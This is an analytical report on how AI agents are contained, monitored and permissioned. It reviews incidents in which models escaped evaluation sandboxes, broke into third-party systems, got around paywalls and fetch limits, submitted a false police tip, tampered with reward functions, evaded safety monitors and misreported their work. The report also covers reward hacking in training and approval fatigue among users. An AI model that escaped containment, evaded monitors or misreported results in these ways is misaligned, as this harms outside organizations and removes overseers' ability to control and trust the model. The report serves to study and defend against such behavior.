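If all three are true, the conclusion follows almost by definition, so the main thing to check is whether they are true of a particular system. The conclusion covers only which targets an agent reaches, not what the agent does to them. For example, an agent with permission to write to a database can still fill it with meaningless data.

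An instruction in the prompt, such as "only test the authorised host", makes out-of-scope actions less likely but can't block them, as the failed freeze at Replit showed. Noumi and colleagues call such an instruction "a request rather than a control". They describe three ways it can fail: the model's output varies from run to run, the instruction can drop out of the context during a long task, and an attacker may plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. They still recommend stating the scope in every prompt because it takes little effort.

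### Actions that bypass the check

Many sandboxes don't check every action. Claude Code's covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, as do the programs that connect the agent to other services. The sandbox is off by default. Even when the user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the user has changed a setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can propose running it again outside. Depending on the settings, that retry may need approval from the user, approval from a second model, or no approval at all.

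Users can close most of these gaps by choosing stricter settings or running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. But someone who reads only that Claude Code "has a sandbox" could easily assume it covers everything the agent does.

Anthropic's proxy checks the name of the site an agent requests but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. If the list of allowed sites includes a file-sharing site, an agent could upload a private document there without breaking any rule that the software enforces. Anthropic warns users that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

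### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The most serious sandbox failure of 2026 came from flaws in software that OpenAI had tested. In July, the company was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software weaknesses and retrieve a hidden answer. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

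On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

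OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the sandbox failed more than once. In late May, one team saw unauthorized messages between agents and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know what this activity meant. In early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. OpenAI restarted its evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways out of the sandbox. A security alert on July 19 led to the discovery of the break-in.

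The agents also had too much access. They were supposed to work separately, but they used the package service to leave each other messages. Checking destinations could not have stopped this, because the service was an allowed destination. Isolating hundreds of runs from the internet was not enough while they shared a service, because one agent's discovery could help all the others.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

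OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could have reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. Even after a reduction that large, an attack can remain likely over many runs. Suppose the standard setup cuts the share of runs that attack the infrastructure from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one attack is still 36 percent when a model attempts all 898 tasks once, and 99 percent when it attempts them ten times.

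OpenAI also has software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not turned it on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate investigation of the models' behavior on the same day as OpenAI's report.

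### Four break-ins through an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

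The first search missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from other kinds of evaluation, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic published this longer account on September 9.

| Model | What it did to real systems | Did it stop? |
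|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | It tried to abort the task, could not, and went on to attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a company that shared its fictional target's name, and deleted records | No, although it recognized that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | No, it kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
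| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to do harm before anyone reviewed the transcripts.

The network connection was already open in these cases, so no model had to defeat a sandbox. The models got into the companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A working network block would have prevented all four incidents, so they don't undermine the argument for outside checks. The design was correct, but the people running the tests had not set it up as they thought they had, and nobody had confirmed that the block was there.

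The prompt made things worse. "You have no internet access" described the environment but didn't forbid anything. When it turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to treat any system they could reach as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered this the main explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own.

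Both conclusions looked weaker by September. Anthropic had restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped in the original run, kept attacking in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.

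The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models. This is right about how the models got online, since the same contractor built all four tests. But it doesn't explain why the models attacked systems they had good reason to think were real. Anthropic examined the models' training to try to explain that.

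A third organization had similar trouble without any misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge but, according to Out-Law, did not explicitly tell them what they were prohibited from doing online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even a flawless sandbox would have allowed these actions, because AISI had not set a boundary for any software to enforce.

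### Did Anthropic's own sandboxes hold?

Anthropic reports better results for the sandboxes it runs itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes how the company used automated monitors to search recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, but none of these exploits compromised systems outside the sandbox.

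This is evidence that a sandbox can hold against capable models, though Anthropic did not say how many runs it did. Even if there were no escapes in 10,000 independent runs, the true escape rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The result is also weak evidence that a sandbox would hold against a future model that is better at finding flaws.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it added more layers, and asked outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt similar practices.

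Most of the new rules concern isolation. By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, testers should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cybersecurity evaluations to stronger isolation. It asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

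Testers should state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase this as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction doesn't block access, but it still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake.

Anthropic also built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests on the recorded incidents.

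A classifier runs outside the model it checks, but it can misjudge an action, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that Noumi and colleagues describe. In Anthropic's tests of older monitors, the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but 7 percent of the internal research model's.

Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 percent. A model's false account of its situation can therefore mislead a monitor, though it can't affect a plain list of allowed destinations. Removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, since the same monitor caught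 the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic's incidents and safeguards still comes from Anthropic. The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers would get employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. METR does not seem to have published its findings on the four incidents yet. They would be especially useful for checking the claim that no model broke through Anthropic's own sandboxes, which outsiders currently cannot verify.

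### What changes as models get better at finding flaws

A misconfigured sandbox and a sandbox with an unknown flaw can lead to the same harm, but they need different remedies. Anthropic could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside website before each evaluation, which takes seconds. OpenAI had no comparable test for its package service, because neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about the flaw.

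Misconfigurations become more dangerous as models improve, though not more common, since people make those mistakes. A strong model can use an open connection to break into a company over a day or more of work, while a weak one might never notice the connection or do much with it. Anthropic's remedy of verifying every environment should keep working however capable models become, as long as testers do it every time. Models can help with the checking.

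Unknown flaws are a harder problem because a sandbox can become less secure without anyone changing it. If a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, the earlier models' failure to escape is no longer good evidence that the sandbox is secure. Developers have to test it again with each new model, and a model that can find a flaw may first do so during an evaluation like OpenAI's. But developers can also use this ability to find and fix flaws before they run anything risky. Anthropic already has unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes, and OpenAI is automating similar tests.

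Adding a second barrier helps, though probably less than multiplying the two failure rates would imply. If a model gets through each of two barriers in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the barriers fail independently, it gets through both in 1 of a million. But a model that can defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the other, and agents that share discoveries don't each have to find their own way through. The true rate would be somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. OpenAI now aims to build its networks so that a single compromised service doesn't give a model access to the internet.

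Removing an opening is more reliable than guarding it. OpenAI's models escaped through a service they needed to install software. If OpenAI had installed the software first and then cut the connection, as it does for Codex in the cloud, the models could not have used that route. But then an agent can't install anything its developers didn't anticipate. Developers can also keep passwords and other credentials out of the sandbox, so that an agent inside has none to steal. This protection lasts only while the agent stays inside. After OpenAI's models escaped, they got some of the credentials they used from the public internet.

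Whether a sandbox holds also depends on how often models try to leave it. Anthropic gave eight models simulated tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Opus 4.6 tried to cross it in 56 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent, compared with 15 percent for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. If these results carry over to real work, newer models try to leave their sandboxes less often, even though they are more capable of breaking out.

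Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, that better safeguards and training had steadily made failures less likely, while the damage one failure could do kept growing with the models' abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May such access was routine. The July incidents fit this description, since a handful of Anthropic's 141,006 runs harmed three organizations.

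## When a developer cuts a model's access, what is left unfixed?

An agent with no internet connection can't break into anyone's website, but it keeps whatever tendency led its developer to cut the connection. In October 2026, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after a review that began in July found more cases of Claude models misusing real websites. The company had already spent part of the year trying to fix flaws in its training tasks, one suspected cause of such behavior.

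### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers four kinds of behavior:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token (a digital key).
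- It used URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, Сизов (2026) writes that the agents had been looking for information online. One of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

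In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and looked for a way around it instead of stopping. A person who is asked to look something up and finds that the data costs money would normally ask whether to pay. Claude treated the fee as a technical problem. The police tip was a different kind of mistake, because nothing blocked the form. The model needed to recognize that it shouldn't send made-up information to people investigating a killing.

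A narrower limit that let the agent read web pages but not submit forms might have prevented the false tip to the police while allowing it to keep searching. But this limit would not necessarily have stopped the other behavior, because an agent can sometimes exploit a badly built server just by requesting a specially written web address.

Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. That seems right about the harm, but the new cases are more worrying in one respect. In September, Anthropic had said that the misbehavior in the cybersecurity tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. Looking things up online is ordinary use, yet some of the models exploited software flaws while doing it.

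### The internet cutoff

Сизов reports that Anthropic said it would keep live internet access off until it was confident that it could control its agents. Anthropic also said that its alignment training, which is meant to make models act as the company intends, was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The cutoff is therefore a stopgap until that training is sufficient.

As TechCrunch points out, search and computer use are central to Anthropic's case that professionals who rely on digital tools will use AI agents. This is a fair criticism of the internet cutoff as a general remedy, because Anthropic can test a model offline for a few months but can't sell a research assistant without internet access.

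As of early December, Anthropic does not seem to have announced that it has restored access, or to have published a measurable condition for doing so. The wording of the condition also varies. Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) describes the cutoff as lasting until the company can guarantee control of its agents, a much higher standard than being confident of it.

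Anthropic's August 31 guidance for outside organizations that test unreleased models comes closest to giving a criterion for restoring access. It says that if an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which a model acts outside its declared scope. If Anthropic uses the same standard for its own evaluations, it could restore access once its monitoring is good enough, even if the models are still just as likely to try to work around a fee.

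A criterion for the models themselves would have to measure their inclination to get around restrictions. Anthropic could give new models the same search tasks, using a recorded copy of the web, and compare how often they try to get around a restriction with the rate for the models that caused the trouble.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic wrote on August 31 that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions, but "they don't address why the model took such actions in the ...". It mainly suspected its reinforcement learning environments. Each is a practice task with tools and a way of scoring the result, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If a model can score well by editing the tests instead of fixing the code, training teaches it to edit the tests. An impossible task has a similar effect, because only a model that cheats can earn the reward.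 Anthropic has found that environments with these defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against the company's intentions.

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. It could correct the model this directly because it noticed the habits within days.

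By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and set a common specification for tasks and rewards. The teams in charge of individual environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

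During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the figure doesn't show how many environments rewarded cheating. Some flaws escaped detection during the clean-up, and human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

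Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented more severe incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones that happened. Both claims are plausible, but the incidents alone can't establish either, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without the clean-up.

### Training a model on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real, flawed environments to find out what effect they could have. In some of these, monitoring had caught a model reward hacking during an actual training run. Anthropic's quality reviewers had found that the others were open to the same kind of cheating.

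The researchers then tested the model on a range of evaluations, including scenarios based on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test and on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Another language model made up the result of every tool call, so the model being tested could not affect any real system.

The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the rule that determines its training score. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Most of this is very different from exploiting a faulty software test. The extra training seems to have taught the model that scoring well justifies a great deal of harm, and the model applied this lesson to new situations.

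Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the experimental model before its extra training and on several of its publicly available models. None of them misbehaved as much as the experimental model did after the training. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two versions differ only in the extra training, while the public models differ from the experimental one in many other ways.

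A comparison with a model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would also help. Any extra training that rewards success might make a model more persistent, even if it never gets a chance to cheat. If the model trained on the repaired environments did not misbehave, cheating would be the likely cause of the original model's misbehavior. Anthropic's August post does not describe such a test. It also gives no rates for the misbehavior, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

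The experiment used a high concentration of bad training environments, whereas most of the environments used to train a production model are presumably sound. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking in training can lead to serious misbehavior, but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of its alignment problems.

Anthropic's September investigation supports this caution. It identified two problems in the models' behavior: recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when that could do harm, and biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The 80-environment experiment offers a good explanation for recklessness, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common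 as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

A developer can sometimes correct a tendency without fully understanding where it came from. When Anthropic added more training environments designed to teach aligned behavior, models did better on a test of biased reasoning that they had not trained on.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The correction is a large improvement, but at that rate the newer models still need a sandbox.

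### The behavior remains wherever the limit ends

A limit on a model only helps where it applies. Anthropic's cutoff covers internal evaluations, but the October cases also came from the company's own use of Claude, and customers run Claude on the live internet every day.

How much this matters depends on where the risk is concentrated. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's online runs are internal evaluations, and each of those runs is $r$ times as likely to cause an incident as a run elsewhere. Cutting internet access for evaluations then prevents this fraction of all incidents:

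$$\frac{sr}{sr+(1-s)}.$$

If evaluations make up 1 percent of runs and are 20 times as risky as other runs, cutting the model's access during them prevents about 17 percent of incidents. Training that halved the model's tendency to cause incidents in all runs would prevent 50 percent. But if evaluations are 200 times as risky, the cutoff prevents about 67 percent, more than the training would.

Defenders of the cutoff can reasonably argue that evaluations are much riskier than ordinary use, so the cutoff can protect the tests while other limits protect the products. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests on models without the safeguards in customers' versions, and it found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed. The argument works well for cyberattacks but less well for the October cases. A safeguard built to detect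 malware may not flag a model for getting around a fee or filling in a form it should have left alone.

Some misbehavior would also remain possible after a developer removed all the access they sensibly could. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. It found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2 percent of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent, or roughly 170 sessions each. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

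Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't stop it from writing a false progress report. Limiting which files the agent could change might have kept it from deleting the test, but its job was to change the tests, and it had to be able to report on its work. For behavior like this, a developer has to change the model or have something else check what it reports.

### A persistent model presses on its limits

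The October cases also support the objection that some models treat a limit as another obstacle to the task. That month, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Mythos 5 had also tried to get around a limit in its July incident. When the software repository PyPI required an email address, the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number it needed to register one. After that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

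Persistence can make a good limit much weaker. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 0.1 percent chance of success. A model that stops when it is blocked gets through in 0.1 percent of runs, but a model that makes 500 independent attempts per run gets through in 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because many repeat the same idea, but a capable agent that works for a day can try many different ones.

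Limits can make this persistence worse if they are present during training. If a model earns a reward only when it gets past a block, training will strengthen its attempts to get past blocks. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments to detect escape attempts, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Some limits leave a model more ways around them than others. If a filter checks web addresses, the model can try different addresses, and if one website charges a fee, the model can look for the data elsewhere. If the computer has no network connection, the model has far less to try. An environment that seems sealed can still have an opening, as OpenAI's did, but a developer can close the opening without waiting for a better-behaved model.

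Blocked escape attempts are also useful evidence. If a sandbox records every attempt, the developer can see which models keep making them and whether new training reduces the number. A developer that counts only successful escapes loses this evidence, because that count can stay at zero while the model's attempts escalate each month.

This objection is therefore strongest when the limits are weak and the model keeps trying to get past them. It also gives developers a practical reason to correct a model even if they plan to keep restricting it, because the same barrier will hold better if the model tries to cross it less often.

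### Testing offline gives less evidence about real use

When a model has no live internet access, Anthropic has to test its search on a substitute, such as a recorded or simulated web. This makes testing safer, but the model may detect the substitute and behave differently, which would make the results a poorer guide to what it will do for customers.

Newer Claude models seem to notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored the evidence that the model had recognized a test and let this shape a substantive choice. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the score was high enough to connect this recognition to something the model did, compared with 36 percent for Opus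 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Mythos 5.2 might have been more careful because it thought someone was watching, or less careful because it thought nothing was real, and the 43 percent figure is consistent with both.

The simulated version of the July incident has the same problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. It is hard to tell from a simulation whether these models would attack a real company, because a model that correctly recognizes the simulation and one that uses that claim as an excuse may act the same way.

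Researchers at OpenAI found that artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, a subject close to what went wrong in Anthropic's October cases. All six models responded correctly less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use.

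The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain at least part of the gap between tests and real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change the results. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed them substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

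These findings somewhat strengthen the case for offline testing. If a model misbehaves mainly because it misunderstands the test, developers can make the purpose clearer or the situation more natural without a live connection. But a clearer purpose could also spoil the test, since a model that knows it is being tested on respecting restrictions may respect them only for that reason. Developers need to compare test results with real use, which they cannot do for a model they have not released.

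Live access did not guarantee good evidence either. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as in the July incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means, though it could have built one offline.

When Anthropic tests an agent on the live internet, website owners also bear risk from an experiment they never agreed to join. Studies such as Zhang's show that researchers can learn a good deal from sessions that users have already chosen to run. Such studies don't replace testing before release, but they weaken the argument that developers need to expose strangers' websites to unreleased models to learn how the models behave.

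The cutoff may already have affected the release of Mythos 5.2 on November 9, a month after Anthropic announced the cutoff. If it was still in force, Anthropic ran the last month of internal evaluations without the live internet that customers' agents can use.

### A limit that works can make the fix less urgent

Once a limit stops the incidents, a company has less reason to spend money fixing the underlying problem. Microsoft's turn cap on Bing Chat may be an example, since the company still said it was evaluating other approaches a year after imposing the cap.

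Limits and corrections can also compete for the same staff. In the months before the July incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. It did not say that anyone working on alignment had to stop, so this isn't evidence that the limits slowed the fix. But a company with fewer people might have had to choose between limiting a model and correcting it.

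The reply is that a limit that disrupts a developer's own work can give it a continuing reason to fix the problem. A 30-turn cap caused Microsoft very little disruption because hardly anyone reached it. Anthropic's cutoff makes it harder to test abilities that its business depends on, so the company has a strong reason to end it. The April freeze had a similar effect. Nobody could change the production environments while it lasted, and the teams responsible for them used the pause to make repairs.

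Wanting to lift a burdensome limit doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will fix the behavior that led to it. The company could restore access because its models have improved, because it can catch misbehavior more quickly, or because it has decided to accept more risk. Outsiders couldn't tell which unless the company published its reasons and measurements.

Outsiders have reason to want more than the company's word. Because the October findings came from a review that began in July, the TechCrunch story describes them as a sign that Anthropic did not know enough about what its own software was doing in real time. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Their concern about trade secrets is legitimate, particularly when an evaluator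 can read internal documents, but control over publication could also keep unfavorable results from the public.

Anthropic says that under its agreement with METR on the cybersecurity incidents, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This gives METR a good chance of finding out what happened, but doesn't guarantee that it can publish what it finds. For the internet cutoff, an outside evaluator could run the same search tasks before and after Anthropic restores access, and publish how often the models tried to get around a restriction each time. Anthropic could allow the publication of those two numbers and still protect its trade secrets.

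## How do users and commercial pressure loosen the limits?

Users can turn off many of the limits on AI agents. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could tell it to stop asking. This benefits both the people who work with an agent all day and the company that sells it, because an agent that doesn't wait for permission gets more done.

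### Experienced users check fewer actions but interrupt more often

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for permission, in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. A typical turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. Anthropic suggests it then declined somewhat because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower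 tasks at work.

The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also trusting the agent with bigger tasks. Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar idea. All three companies sell AI, and the term makes users' caution sound like wasted capacity.

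More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

Users may become less vigilant. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another thought that following an agent too closely could defeat the purpose of using one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this "approval fatigue" a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects some attackers to cause it deliberately.

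Anthropic prefers to think that users supervise more selectively as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer oversight than it looks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are evidently following the work, but they might not notice a dangerous command. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, those users could interrupt twice as many turns without watching any more closely.

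The most experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study compares experience levels only among accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of these people may have turned off the prompts in their first week.

Both explanations are probably partly right, with users paying more attention to the agent's progress and less to each command. That works well when someone can spot a mistake halfway through and undo it, but badly when a command deletes a database in a second. It also requires an agent that stops when told to. Summer Yue told her email agent three times to stop, and it kept deleting emails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of 5 of the 30 agents it covered could not easily intervene until the agent had finished.

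People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds, because its automated method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Anthropic replaces the prompts with a classifier

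In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two existing ways to avoid the prompts. One was a sandbox, which was safe, but users had to configure it for each new capability. The other was a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which let the agent do anything without asking.

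Auto mode is a third option, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Large business customers initially had to turn it on themselves. In October, the company said it would extend the default to most of its other apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, notes that some actions skip the classifier.

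By August, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click through by reflex. They may, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Only the first two of its four main published results compare auto mode with people approving prompts.

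| Test | Result with auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command shown to 1,053 paid testers | Caught 89% | Testers caught 13.6% |
| Real sessions flagged for safety review, May to June 2026 | 2.4% had serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for | 6.3% with manual approval |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 7% | Missed 12% before Anthropic improved it |
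| Hidden instructions planted by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | No attack succeeded | 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check on their actions |

The strongest evidence that users loosen the limits comes from the experiment with paid testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed.

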